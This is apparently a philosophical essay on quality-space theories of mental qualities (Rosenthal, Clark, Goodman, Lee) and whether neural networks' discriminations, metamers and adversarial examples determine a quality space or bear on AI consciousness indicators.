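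The similarity of two qualities depends on the number of JNDs between the corresponding stimuli. If a red is 20 JNDs from an orange and 60 from a blue, it is more similar to the orange. Many chains of JNDs connect any two colours, so the count presumably uses the shortest. The philosopher Holger Lyre objects that JNDs only separate pairs of stimuli and cannot put experiences in order. But the pairs link into chains, and the length of a chain provides an order.

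For Rosenthal, each quality is the mental property that enables a subject to discriminate a particular stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. A quality's identity does not depend on similarity to distant colours, so if a person lost the ability to tell blues apart, their reds would stay the same.

### Whether two colours require two qualities

The argument's first step may be too strong. In *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, Papineau (2015) accepts that people can detect differences among well over a million coloured surfaces shown side by side, but denies that they have a million conscious colour responses. He suggests that people have two kinds of perceptual state. A categorical state classifies a single surface as one of perhaps a hundred kinds, such as orange or navy blue. A relational state registers that two adjacent surfaces differ, and perhaps which of them is redder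 or brighter.

If shades of orange are numbered so that each is just noticeably different from the next, then on Papineau's view, seeing shade 23 beside shade 24 can be exactly like seeing shade 27 beside shade 28. Both pairs look orange, with the same slight difference between the two shades. Papineau also cites a 1955 study in which people could reliably judge only a few dozen colours as the same or different when they saw them one after another. People may never have had a conscious response precise enough to pick out the exact shade, though the usual explanation is that they forget it.

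If Papineau is right, a map of JNDs has far more positions than a person has conscious colour qualities. Rosenthal could reply that the visual system needs detailed information about each of two surfaces to work out how they differ, and that the states carrying this information are unconscious qualities. But not every state that carries such information can count as a quality, or the responses of the cones would count too. Berger and Rosenthal (2025) argue in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* that qualities, unlike mere registration in the retina, can be accurate or inaccurate. A red quality is accurate only if something red caused it. This does not obviously exclude the cones, since one could also call a cone's response inaccurate when something other than its usual cause produces it.

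Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, rejects more of the theory, arguing that there are no mental qualities of the kind that Rosenthal describes.

### Discrimination without awareness

This definition of a mental quality does not mention consciousness, so if people discriminate stimuli without awareness, they have mental qualities that are not conscious. *Qualities and Consciousness* (Rosenthal, 2023) reviews evidence that people do discriminate stimuli this way. When a mask prevents people from consciously seeing a coloured stimulus, they can still guess its colour with more than 80% accuracy. Liam Norman and colleagues also found that an unseen stimulus affected the processing of a visible one when the two matched in surface colour.

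An experiment by the philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that discrimination can be finer than appearance even for consciously seen colours. Participants viewed pairs of adjacent patches. Some pairs were identical, and others differed too little to notice consciously, always with increasing wavelength. Whenever a participant judged two patches to be the same, a disc appeared, and the participant adjusted its hue to match them. The settings rose more or less systematically with the wavelengths of the patches. Rosenthal concludes that the participants registered differences they were unaware of, and that even a conscious quality can therefore have unconscious aspects.

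Part of this result may not require unconscious perception. Patches far apart in the series may have looked different because small steps add up, and the settings would then have had to rise somewhere in between. Averaging can also reveal a difference that single judgments miss. Suppose each setting contains random error with a standard deviation of 1, and two patches differ by 0.3. One setting for each patch would order them correctly only 58% of the time, but averages of 100 settings per patch would do so 98% of the time. A fairer test would compare single matches with single forced choices about the same pair.

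Arnaud Beauny and colleagues (2020) came closer to such a test. They showed images so briefly that people could consciously detect but not consciously identify them. When forced to choose, participants still identified the images well above chance.

A sceptic could attribute such guesses to brain processes that are not mental. Rosenthal replies that the same processes could then explain conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would contribute nothing to it. His reply assumes that both kinds of discrimination have the same explanation, but conscious perception might enable discriminations that unconscious processing cannot.

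A map of qualities does not show which of them, if any, are conscious. Young and colleagues leave that question to a separate theory of consciousness.

### Clark's alternative: judged similarity

Clark builds a quality space from three relations among stimuli: whether they match, whether a subject can discriminate them over repeated trials, and which of two stimuli a third resembles more. Judgments of resemblance make it practical to build the space through multidimensional scaling. Researchers collect these judgments for many sets of three samples, then look for an arrangement of points whose distances agree with them. Suppose people judge that red is closer to orange than to yellow, and that yellow is closer to orange than to red. If the three colours lie on a line, orange must lie between the other two.

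Rosenthal accepts scaling as a shortcut, since finding every JND would take far too long, but objects to making judged similarity the foundation of the theory. An experimenter can present the same stimulus twice but cannot check that it produces the same quality twice, so judgments about the qualities themselves have no independent test. In two studies that Rosenthal cites, people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when they compared subjective appearances than when they compared properties of the objects. Some similarity questions also have no obvious answer, such as whether red is closer to turquoise or to forest green. Researchers can train animals to respond to JNDs, but it is unclear how to ask an animal about relative similarity.

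Most of these objections concern judgments about one's own experiences, which Clark does not need. Clark's subjects compare coloured patches, and "discrimination always has as its terms classes of stimuli". Clark's advice to "mention no stimuli", which Rosenthal quotes, concerns how to define a quality such as orange. Clark still uses stimuli as evidence when building the space. The question about turquoise remains a fair challenge, although researchers can at least measure how consistently people answer it.

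Rosenthal and Clark also disagree about whether the number of JNDs is the right measure of similarity. Clark objects that the distance between stimuli a JND apart varies. If he means physical distance, the variation doesn't matter, because the space represents how stimuli appear. If he means that some barely noticeable steps look larger than others, he needs a measure of similarity other than the number of JNDs, and Rosenthal denies that there is one. People's judgments are the obvious candidate. If people consistently judged 30 steps in one part of the colour space to be a smaller difference than 25 steps in another, Rosenthal would have to say they were wrong about similarity.

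Clark's approach also makes it easier to say what different people have in common. When asked to pick a green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, people with normal colour vision reliably choose different chips. So no single stimulus defines that green for everyone, but it can have a corresponding position in each person's space. Rosenthal's local relations cannot identify that position by themselves, since nearly every colour has neighbours on all sides, so he needs the stimulus to identify the quality.

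The role of stimuli also matters for a thought experiment in which red things look to one person the way green things look to another. Clark considers this conceivable, but expects behaviour to reveal it because the colour space is asymmetrical. For instance, the most saturated yellow looks closer to white than the most saturated red does.

Rosenthal argues that if a space were symmetrical, its two halves would represent the same qualities twice, and the space would in effect fold over on itself. This conflicts with the theory's starting point. If a creature distinguishes five shades in a row whose structure is the same in both directions, folding the row would give the lightest and darkest shades the same quality, although the creature can tell them apart. Known quality spaces are asymmetrical, so the problem may never arise in practice, but it shows that a quality's position in the structure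 cannot always determine its identity.

### When matching is not transitive

Matching cannot be the same thing as having the same quality, or the two ends of the row of colour samples described earlier would share a quality despite looking different. In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter criterion, which counts two qualities as identical only if they match exactly the same qualities. Applied to samples, it works as follows:

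| Sample | Samples that it matches |
|---|---|
| A | A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, D |
| D | C, D |

A person who compares A with B directly finds no difference, but C matches B and not A, so A and B have different qualities. Each of the four stimuli has a different list of matches, so there are four qualities. Having the same list is a transitive relation, unlike matching, so defining sameness of quality this way removes the contradiction.

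The result depends on which samples are available. Without C and D, samples A and B would have the same list and therefore the same quality. Adding samples has the opposite effect. Suppose a person matches any two lights that are less than a fixed distance apart on some scale, and every light on that scale is available. Then no two different lights match exactly the same set of lights, so every physical difference along the scale, even one much smaller than a JND, makes a difference in quality.

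Farkas raises a more basic difficulty in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance*. Being unable to discriminate two things means lacking evidence that they are distinct, which is not the same as their sharing an appearance.

Goodman also showed that the JND relation need not be symmetric. Suppose samples lie at 0, 0.9 and 2 on a scale, and a person can distinguish samples more than 1 apart. The nearest distinguishable sample above 0 is at 2, but the nearest distinguishable sample below 2 is at 0.9. Rosenthal regards such cases as ordinary irregularities of very fine measurement that researchers can adjust for.

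Rosenthal also accepts that qualities may overlap, and adapts a method from Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021) that represents each quality by a region instead of a point. Lee uses regions mainly because experiences vary in precision. An apple may look crimson when seen straight on, but only red, with no particular shade, from the corner of the eye. A region containing many shades can represent this unspecific red, which no single point can.

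Regions also explain why matching is not transitive. If the regions for two stimuli do not overlap, the subject can be sure that the stimuli differ. If they partly overlap, the subject cannot be sure. Lee measures overlap as

overlap(A, B) = size of the shared region / average size of A and B

Suppose region A runs from 0 to 10, B from 6 to 16 and C from 12 to 22. A and B have an overlap of 0.4, as do B and C, while A and C share nothing. Lee estimates the chance that someone will judge A the same as B, and B the same as C, but A different from C by multiplying the first two overlaps by 1 minus the third:

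0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.16

Lee allows that the true chance may only rise and fall with this number.

Lee's framework also makes it harder to infer qualities from discriminations. In Lee's view, mental qualities can be more or less precise but the colours of objects cannot, so a map of qualities needs more structure than a map of perceptible colours. Lee also distinguishes imprecision from noise. Suppose Achilles sees a scarlet chip as an exact shade every time, but the shade varies randomly from trial to trial, while Zagreus sees the same unspecific red every time. Both will confuse similar chips, and a test might give them the same just-noticeable difference even though their qualities are very different.

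### Rosenthal's reply on metamers

Rosenthal argues that metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same, are not a problem for a theory that begins with stimuli. They elicit the same mental quality, so they are just noticeably different from neighbouring stimuli in the same way as any other stimuli. Young and colleagues explain that the space arranges stimuli by how a subject discriminates them, regardless of their physical properties. Indistinguishable mixtures of wavelengths therefore occupy one position and determine one quality.

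For example, the yellow light at 590 nm produces the same cone responses as the mixture of green and red. A slightly redder light differs from both by the same amount in its effect on the cones. An observer who can just distinguish it from the yellow can therefore just distinguish it from the mixture. The same is true of every other light, so the two metamers have the same neighbours and also meet Goodman's criterion.

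As Rosenthal words it, shared neighbours follow from a shared quality. But researchers observe discriminations and have to infer the qualities, so they must argue from shared neighbours to a shared quality. That argument depends on the assumption that metamers agree in all their relations to other stimuli. Samples A and B in the table show that matching each other is not enough.

The reply also assumes fixed viewing conditions. *Into the Rabbit Hole* points out that objects that reflect light differently can still match under some lighting and for some observers. Clark treats matching as a relation among eight terms: the two stimuli, the observer, the observer's state of adaptation, the lighting, the surroundings, the viewing angle and the apparent size. Rosenthal can accept this, since each map describes one individual at one time. But two paints that share a position in daylight may have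 different positions under a lamp.

Rosenthal also assumes that forced choice, priming and matching all count as evidence of discrimination, so two stimuli that look the same still have different qualities if any of these methods shows that the subject perceives a difference. Subjects cannot tell metameric lights apart by any of these methods, because the lights produce the same cone responses.

Other human metamers, such as two samples of white noise, may look the same, but someone who examined one small area at a time might well tell them apart. Berger and Rosenthal hold that people can perceive low-level properties such as colour, shape and location through mental qualities alone, but also need a concept to see a dog as a dog. On that view, the two samples can look alike as wholes while the mental qualities involved in seeing their parts differ.

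## Whether a network's discrimination classes fix its quality space

A network's discrimination classes determine which inputs share a position in a quality space, but they do not order those positions. An ordering also requires near-matches, pairs of inputs that produce slightly different activations but that the system still does not tell apart. Near-matches are harder to define for a network than for a person, mainly because most networks have no noise.

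### The case for yes

Thompson (1995), in a review of Clark's earlier book *Sensory Qualities*, describes how Clark argues from physical effects to qualities. A scientist first shows that two stimuli affect an early stage of someone's sensory system similarly enough to make them globally indiscriminable, meaning that no third stimulus is discriminable from just one of them. Clark then uses information theory and Goodman's account of identity to argue that globally indiscriminable stimuli present the same quality.

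The same argument works for a network, and its starting point is easier to check. Suppose that whether a network matches two inputs depends only on their activations at stage l. Then some fixed rule m takes the two lists of activations and returns "match" or "no match":

x matches z exactly when m(fₗ(x), fₗ(z)) = match

The rule m decides whether two inputs match using only their activations fₗ. It could be a distance threshold, a trained readout or the rest of the network. If x′ is an exact metamer of x, then fₗ(x′) equals fₗ(x), so replacing x with x′ cannot change the result of m. The two inputs therefore match exactly the same inputs, and by Goodman's criterion they have the same quality.

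Kleiner (2024) points out in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* that on Clark's account, each class of globally indiscriminable stimuli is one quality. A network's inputs therefore fall into well-defined classes, each a candidate for a quality. By Rosenthal's definition of a mental quality, the network would not need to be conscious to have mental qualities.

Inputs with different activations may also share a quality. Suppose a network has only four inputs, with activations of 0, 0.3, 5 and 5.2, and matches those whose activations differ by at most 1. The inputs at 0 and 0.3 match each other and nothing else, so they have the same list of matches. The same is true of the inputs at 5 and 5.2. The four inputs therefore fall into four exact classes but have only two qualities.

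As with Goodman's samples, adding inputs can split these qualities but never merge them, because two lists of matches that differ will still differ when they get longer. But no added input can separate two exact metamers, so the exact classes are the finest division that Goodman's criterion can produce at a given stage.

### What the classes leave out

A set of classes with no relations between them is a very poor sort of space. Consider four stimuli that produce these activations in two networks:

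| Stimulus | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

In both networks, each stimulus has a different activation, so the exact classes are the same. If two stimuli count as matching when their activations differ by at most 1, then in Network 1, A matches B, B matches C, and C matches D, which gives the order A-B-C-D. In Network 2, A matches C, C matches B, and B matches D, which gives A-C-B-D. If the stimuli were red, orange, yellow and green lights, the color next to red would be orange in Network 1 and yellow in Network 2.

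Each network also has four qualities under Goodman's criterion, because no two stimuli have the same list of matches. The lists contain all the information needed to order the stimuli, but grouping them by whether their lists are identical discards that information. Recovering the order therefore requires the near-matches as well as the classes.

Kleiner's paper suggests measuring how much the near-matches add by counting the rearrangements of the points that preserve every relation. Four unrelated classes allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rearrangements. Once near-matches put the classes in a row, only two remain, keeping the order or reversing it. Because reversing the row preserves every relation, A and D can't be told apart by their positions in it. Rosenthal's symmetrical quality space had the same problem. A real network's space is probably too irregular to be symmetrical, but nobody can tell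 from its classes alone.

Rosenthal builds a space from just noticeable differences (JNDs), and with so few stimuli these are not enough either. In Network 1, the nearest stimulus that differs noticeably from A is C, and the nearest that differs noticeably from B is D. Linking these neighbours would produce two separate pairs, A-C and B-D. The matches connect the pairs, and Rosenthal does want a quality space to preserve how sets of indiscriminable stimuli overlap.

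Lee's regions can represent both kinds of information. If each stimulus in Network 1 has a region extending 0.6 on either side of its activation, A's region runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and B's from 0.4 to 1.6. These two regions overlap slightly, while A's and C's do not. Overlapping regions then represent that two stimuli match within the threshold, and identical regions represent that they belong to the same exact class.

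### Where the threshold comes from

The order A-B-C-D depended on a threshold of 1. Other thresholds give Network 1 different qualities:

| Threshold | Qualities by Goodman's criterion | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B, C and D | None |
| 1 | A, B, C and D | A-B-C-D |
| 2 | A, D, and one shared by B and C | The shared quality lies between A and D |
| 3 | One shared by all four | None |

The threshold affects both the number of qualities and their arrangement. A network without noise has a threshold of zero, so it has no near-matches and no order. The experimenter chooses any other threshold for such a network.

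Experimenters also make such choices when they test people. Rosenthal notes that they count a participant as discriminating two stimuli if the participant reports a difference on at least a set percentage of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes higher. But this choice only changes the size of the steps. In the earlier example with noise, requiring 75% correct answers gave a JND of about 0.95, and requiring 90% would give 1.81. Without noise, the JND is zero at either percentage.

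A more promising reply is that researchers could raise the threshold gradually and record when each pair begins to match, instead of picking one threshold. In Network 1, A begins to match B at a threshold of 1, C at 2 and D at 3, so A is most similar to B and least similar to D. Clark constructs a quality space from this kind of information about relative similarity.

A real stage has thousands of activations, and researchers need a way to combine them into a distance. Suppose a stage has two activations and three inputs produce (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second input is closer to the first than the third is. Multiplying the first activation by 10, and dividing by 10 every weight that the next stage applies to it, leaves the network's outputs the same for every input. But the second input now produces (10, 0) and is further from the first than the third is. A network's outputs therefore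 cannot determine which of its internal activations are close together.

Noise from the network's surroundings could solve both problems. A camera never records a scene exactly the same way twice, so the activations for a single scene vary. Suppose each of the two activations varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The input at (1, 0) is then 2 standard deviations from (0, 0), and the input at (0, 2) is 4 standard deviations away. Multiplying the first activation by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so these distances do not change.

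The resulting quality space would be specific to a network with a particular camera in particular conditions. Rosenthal's maps of people's qualities are just as specific, so this is not a serious objection. But a network that receives only fixed image files has no threshold of this kind.

### Which stage counts

A photograph of a bear and its late-stage metamer belong to the same class at a late stage but to different classes at the first. Clark's argument can begin with an early stage and ignore the rest because human colour metamers already match at the cones. Late-stage model metamers lack this early match. Feather and colleagues note that the stages before the matched one generally respond differently to a metamer and its original.

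Rosenthal's theory concerns what a whole subject can discriminate. This suggests choosing the stage by the rule that two inputs share a quality only if none of the system's possible responses can distinguish them. For people, the rule includes early stages of processing, since a same/different judgment can draw on any part of the sensory system. Clark counts as sensory all the processing from the sense organs up to the association areas of the cortex, which combine the results of earlier stages.

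An ordinary classifier has only one way to respond, and its early activations can affect that response only through the later ones. A difference that disappears before the later activations therefore has no effect on its behaviour. The rule selects the late classes for this reason, so the bear and the static do share a quality.

This answer can change if developers add another output. Suppose two images produce the activations (4, 1) and (4, 6) at an intermediate stage, and the network's label depends only on the first number, so the classifier cannot discriminate the images. If developers then attach an output that uses the second number to estimate distance, the enlarged system can discriminate them, even though the original network's weights have not changed. A quality would therefore depend on the system around a state as well as on the state itself. This is consistent with Rosenthal's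 view, which defines qualities by what they enable a subject to do, but it will be hard to accept for someone who thinks redness is an intrinsic feature of an experience.

Thompson makes the related criticism of Clark that different quality spaces can describe the same perceiver in different contexts. For example, the dimensions along which colours vary depend on whether people see them as surfaces or as light through an aperture. People, like networks, can therefore have several quality spaces. But a whole person does the discriminating in each context, so the comparison does not entitle researchers to choose whichever stage of a network they like.

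### Which inputs count

A network for images can process any array of pixel values, and nearly all such arrays look like static. Restricting the map to natural images only removes members from the exact classes, so the remaining inputs are divided as before, but it can have a large effect on near-matches. If C is missing from Network 1, A and B match each other and nothing else, so they share a quality. D matches only itself, and no chain of matches connects it to the others. In Rosenthal's theory, the lack of such a chain separates sounds from colours. If that were enough to separate two senses, D would even belong to a different sense from A and B.

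Such gaps are unlikely if every pixel array is allowed. Changing one value at a time by one brightness level can turn any image into any other, in at most 38,384,640 steps for an image of 150,528 values. If the network cannot discriminate any image in this series from the next, the series forms a chain of matches.

One argument for the smaller set is that a network's perceptual role concerns the things it normally encounters. A bear detector in a forest never encounters the synthesized static, so its response to static may seem irrelevant to the function of its states.

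The set of all possible inputs fits the theory better than the set of natural images. Rosenthal wants to represent every quality available to an individual, including those the individual may never use. The set of all possible inputs is also clearly defined, whereas natural images might or might not include a photograph of a television showing static. Using all possible inputs also gives the finest division into qualities, since adding inputs never merges qualities.

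Kleiner notes that experimenters also have considerable freedom in choosing stimuli for people, so a researcher may reasonably map only natural images for a particular purpose. But that map would omit some of the network's capacities, and the unrecognizable metamers would be missing only because the researcher excluded them.

### What "physically closer" means

By Rosenthal's definition, two stimuli are just noticeably different if a subject can tell them apart but could not do so if they were physically any closer. This assumes that bringing two stimuli closer together makes them harder to discriminate. Suppose a researcher blends a photograph of a bear with a metamer that looks like static, and one stage of the network responds as follows:

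| Share of static in the blend | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the network distinguishes the photograph from all three blends but not from the pure static, which is physically the furthest from it. The 50% blend is physically closer to the photograph than the 75% blend is, but its activation differs more from the photograph's.

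Colour metamers can also be physically far apart, but a gradual change from one to the other never leaves the discrimination class. Each cone adds up the effects of the light it receives, so a blend of two metamers is also a metamer of both. For example, half of the yellow light from the earlier example combined with half of the green and red mixture still gives an L-cone response of 89.3 and an M-cone response of 45.3. A blend of two network metamers is not guaranteed to stay in their class, because the network's stages are not linear.

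The difference matters for Rosenthal's reply on metamers, which depends on metamers having the same barely discriminable neighbours. Suppose someone alters the bear photograph just enough for the network to tell it from the original. The network can also tell the altered photograph from the static, by the same difference in activation. But the altered photograph is physically close to the original and far from the static, so on a strict reading of the definition it is just noticeably different only from the original. The two metamers share a quality by Goodman's criterion but do not have the same physical neighbours.

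Kleiner raises a more general problem. Varying a stimulus gradually requires a topology, which specifies which changes count as continuous, and different topologies can produce different quality spaces. Rosenthal replied to Kleiner that researchers should use the one topology that physical reality has. Kleiner accepts this in theory but doubts that it would help in a laboratory, since quantum electrodynamics would presumably define that topology.

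This is easier for networks because an image is a finite list of numbers. If the numbers can vary continuously, the same changes count as continuous under all the usual measures of distance. But which images are closer still depends on the measure. Changing one value by 0.5 moves an image by an L2 distance of 0.5, while changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each moves it by 1. Under the L∞ measure, the distances are 0.5 and 0.01, so the order is reversed.

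Rosenthal could avoid the problem by leaving physical distance out of the definition and using only the pattern of matches. The altered photograph would then be a neighbour of both the bear and the static, because it stands in the same relation to each. The method would still be objective in Rosenthal's sense, because experimenters would control every stimulus. The change also fits Young and colleagues' view that the physical properties of stimuli do not determine their positions. Rosenthal would also have to use chains of matches instead of physical closeness to separate the senses.

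### Differences that the system never uses

Some differences between a network's activations cannot affect its output. ResNet50 calculates scores for 1,000 categories from its last 2,048 features, and each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Because 1,000 weighted sums can depend on at most 1,000 independent directions, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. A researcher could still train a separate readout to detect these changes.

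If a difference cannot affect any output, the network cannot use it to discriminate anything, so on Rosenthal's definition it should not count as a difference in quality. By this standard, even the exact classes at the feature stage are too small. The class of images that receive the same 1,000 scores has at least 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 dimensions at a regular point, compared with at least 148,480 for images with the same features.

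Vision-language models are a harder case, because their encoders often preserve differences that do not show up in their answers. Sometimes the answers do reflect the difference when the question is reworded or the answer format is changed. One such success shows that the model can discriminate the images, just as a person who fails one kind of test may pass another.

If the difference appears only after developers retrain the language part, the evidence is weaker, because retraining changes the model being tested. Similarly, when a person learns to distinguish two wines by taking a course, the course may have taught them to use a difference in quality that was already there, or it may have produced the difference. It would help to know whether the wines affected the person differently before the course, perhaps through priming or forced guesses. The equivalent test for a model is whether,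 before retraining, the two images lead to different probabilities for its answers, even when its preferred answer is the same.

That test may be too easy to pass without a threshold, since almost any change to an image will alter the probabilities slightly. Many language models choose their answers at random according to these probabilities, and this randomness can provide a threshold. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.50 for one image and 0.51 for another. An observer who sees a single answer and knows that the two images are equally likely can guess which one the model received with at most 50.5% accuracy. To reach 75%, the probabilities would have to differ by 0.5, for example 0.25 and 0.75. In such a model, near-matches can come from the system's own behaviour, although they will still depend on the question.

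### The quality-space indicator

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, draw on scientific theories to list 14 properties that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Their working hypothesis is that the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. One of the properties, HOT-4, is "sparse and smooth coding generating a 'quality space'".

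HOT-4 comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, according to which a perceptual state is conscious when a monitoring mechanism identifies it as reliable rather than as noise. The theory uses quality spaces to explain why conscious states feel the way they do. The harder two features are for the system to discriminate, the more similar they feel, and features it cannot discriminate feel the same. To experience the red of a tulip, for example, a person needs an implicit grasp of how similar it is to the red of an apple and how different it is from the green of a new leaf.

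One hypothesis is that this implicit knowledge depends on how perceptual systems encode qualities. In a sparse code, relatively few neurons represent each quality. In a smooth code, the representation varies continuously instead of dividing stimuli into absolute categories.

A system could have HOT-4 without being conscious. According to perceptual reality monitoring theory, consciousness is impossible without qualities, so a quality space is necessary. But the theory also requires the properties labelled HOT-1 to HOT-3, which include the monitoring mechanism. Butlin and colleagues think AI systems could meet HOT-4 fairly easily. Every layer of a deep network has a continuous range of possible activations, and developers can make these sparse with standard methods, such as penalizing large activations.

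A smooth function can have adversarial examples, so their existence doesn't show that a network is not smooth. The linear classifier described earlier was very sensitive to changes in one direction, but its score still changed continuously as its label went from "bear" to "truck".

In the earlier example of a feature adversary, the stage computed x₁ + 100x₂, the truck was at (0, 0) and the bear was at (1, 0). With a threshold of 0.1, ten steps separate the truck's activation of 0 from the bear's activation of 1. Each step requires a change of 0.1 in x₁ on the way to the real bear, but a change of only 0.001 in x₂ on the way to the feature adversary at (0, 0.01). Both routes pass through the same activations in the same order, so the network's quality space is equally smooth along each, but people see no change along the second route.

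A smooth network can still have metamers, because smoothness limits how much activations can change when an input changes slightly but does not require them to change when the input changes a lot. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image is perfectly smooth. Requiring distant images to have distant activations would conflict with recognition, which requires invariance to some large changes, such as a new viewing angle.

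Adversarial examples and metamers show that some small changes to an image greatly alter a network's activations, while some large changes barely alter them, but the space of activations may still be smooth. A network could meet HOT-4's smoothness requirement and still arrange images in a way that no person would recognize. Butlin and colleagues cite evidence that similarities among a network's responses to many visual stimuli resemble similarities in brain activity, although they add that later studies complicate this picture. As with brain scores, this resemblance may not extend to synthesized images.

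Sparseness may even add flat directions. In the two-unit network, (2, 2) and (0, 4) share a class because the second unit is zero for both. Another method that Butlin and colleagues mention reduces the information that activations carry about the input, which would tend to make the classes larger. Whether people share the added invariances would depend on what information the network lost.

HOT-4 also has a problem with noiseless networks. If similarity is the inverse of discriminability, such a network cannot have degrees of similarity, because every pair of distinct qualities would be perfectly discriminable and so equally dissimilar, however smooth the code. Butlin and colleagues treat HOT-4 as independent of the other three properties from the same theory. But one of those, HOT-1, is "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules", and a network with a smooth code may need the noisy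 kind to have degrees of similarity.

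## What a mismatch with human discrimination implies

People easily tell a photograph of a bear from a metamer that looks like static, but a network may respond to both in the same way. This mismatch could mean that the network has a quality space unlike ours, or that it discriminates inputs without having mental qualities. It may also matter less than it seems to, either because it is unfair to compare a network trained on one task with a whole visual system, or because only natural stimuli matter and people and networks agree well enough about those.

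### A quality space unlike the human one

People differ in what they can discriminate, and Rosenthal expects their mental qualities to differ accordingly. Suppose a colour-blind person has no M cones but normal L cones. By the sensitivities given earlier, 247 photons of red light at 630 nm excite the L cones as much as 100 photons of yellow light at 590 nm. S cones hardly respond to either light, so this person cannot tell them apart. A typical observer can, because the M cones respond 13.1 to the red and 45.3 to the yellow. The natural conclusion is that the colour-blind person has a different quality space, with fewer dimensions, rather than no quality space at all. Likewise, a mismatch with typical human discrimination does not rule out that a network has a quality space.

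A network could have different qualities from ours, or it could have similar qualities in response to different stimuli. Rosenthal discusses a human case of the second possibility, in which a grey banana can produce the mental quality of yellow, the colour people remember bananas having. Rosenthal doesn't count this against the theory, because it aims to map the qualities a person can have, not to predict which one occurs on each occasion. Static might likewise produce a network's ordinary bear quality by mistake. But an experimenter can avoid the banana effect, for example by showing the same grey as a plain patch. A classifier without noise responds identically to exact metamers in every test, so Rosenthal's method has to assign the bear and the static the same quality.

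Yetter-Chappell's *Low-Res Consciousness* (2025) suggests another way a network's experiences might differ from ours. Experiences can leave some details open, as Lee also holds for colours seen from the corner of the eye. Yetter-Chappell argues that if experience can leave some range of a feature open, there is no principled limit to how wide that range could be for another kind of mind, such as a future AI. On this view, a network whose responses don't depend on which way a bear is facing might experience the bear as facing no particular way.

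Yetter-Chappell separates this from the much easier claim that a representation can omit details, as the sentence "a man walks into a bar" omits the man's height. A network's invariances show only that its representations omit details. Yetter-Chappell's evidence about human peripheral vision is that physiology and introspection agree, but an image classifier makes no introspective reports. The idea also doesn't fit the bear and the static well. An experience can leave open a range of directions or shades, but it is hard to say what an experience would have in common with both a bear and static.

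### Discrimination without mental qualities

A photodiode can signal whether a room is light or dark, but few people would say it has a mental quality for each. Rosenthal's definition does not imply that it does, because the definition covers only perceptual states, and Rosenthal describes sensations as states of sentient creatures. Anyone who wants to derive a network's mental qualities from its discriminations must therefore first show that its states are perceptual in Rosenthal's sense.

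Rosenthal's argument for unconscious qualities does not supply this step, because it starts from conscious discrimination, and we cannot assume that a network discriminates consciously.

A closer match with human discrimination would not show that a network has mental qualities either. A colorimeter measures tristimulus values, and a perfect one would sort lights into the same classes as a standard human observer, but most people would still deny that it has a mental quality of red. Matching human discrimination is therefore not enough for having mental qualities, and it isn't necessary, since colour-blind people have them without matching the standard observer.

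Byrne argues that people don't have Rosenthal's mental qualities either. Rosenthal holds that "red" has two meanings, one for the colour of a tomato and one for the property of the experience. Byrne replies that people can sensibly say that an afterimage, the coloured patch they seem to see after staring at something bright, is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, this should sound as odd as saying that a person and a low-carb diet are both healthy. Byrne concludes that "red" has no such second meaning and that there are no such mental qualities.

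Rosenthal could say that mental qualities exist but that ordinary language has no words for them. Byrne thinks Rosenthal can't reply this way, because his theory of consciousness requires people to have thoughts about their mental qualities all the time. The reply would be easier to make for a network, because a researcher would infer its qualities from its discriminations alone. But if Byrne is right about people, the argument for attributing such qualities to networks can no longer rely on the human case, however closely their discriminations match ours.

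### One task against a whole visual system

Feather and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about fairness by asking people to recognize metamers instead of distinguishing them from the originals. This test is easier for a metamer to pass, but people still mostly fail to recognize late-stage metamers. The complaint can therefore explain why people notice a difference, but it isn't enough to explain why they can't recognize a bear in a metamer of a bear image.

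One proposal is that brains separate variables without discarding them. In the earlier example, the same word in two voices gave (2, 5) and (2, 9). If another word in the first voice gives (7, 5), all three sounds have different positions. A network that keeps only the first number, which represents the word, gives 2, 2 and 7, so two of the sounds share a position. If brains keep both variables, people can ignore a difference between two stimuli when naming them and still have different mental qualities for each.

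Brains probably represent some differences between stimuli and discard others. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes research on monkeys in which neurons in the late visual area IT represent faces along about 50 dimensions. It also cites evidence of "null" dimensions, along which a stimulus can change without affecting the neurons' responses. Stimuli that differ only along null dimensions are metamers for those neurons, although other neurons may register the difference.

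Besides training on several tasks, Feather and colleagues suggest using generative models, which estimate how probable an image is given a label. The networks they tested estimate how probable a label is given an image, and this can hide how poor an example the image is. Suppose bears and trucks are equally common and are the only options, and a patch of static has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ among pictures of bears and 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰ among pictures of trucks. The probability that it is a bear is then

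10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰¹⁰) = 0.9999999999

A classifier that outputs only the probability of each label given the image gives "bear" a probability of almost 1 for the static. A generative model also assigns a probability to the image itself, here 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which might be hundreds of orders of magnitude lower than for a real photograph of a bear. Feather and colleagues cited signs that generative training brings networks closer to people on small tasks, but noted in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to build such models with human-level recognition.

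Researchers could test whether the mismatch arises because the original training task was too narrow. They could train one copy of a speech network to identify words and another to identify both words and speakers, then compare metamers from a stage that serves both tasks. A third copy could learn words and arbitrary labels, to check whether any extra task has the same effect. If people still heard only noise in the metamers of the copy trained on words and speakers, the narrow task would be a less plausible cause of the mismatch.

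### Whether people have private invariances

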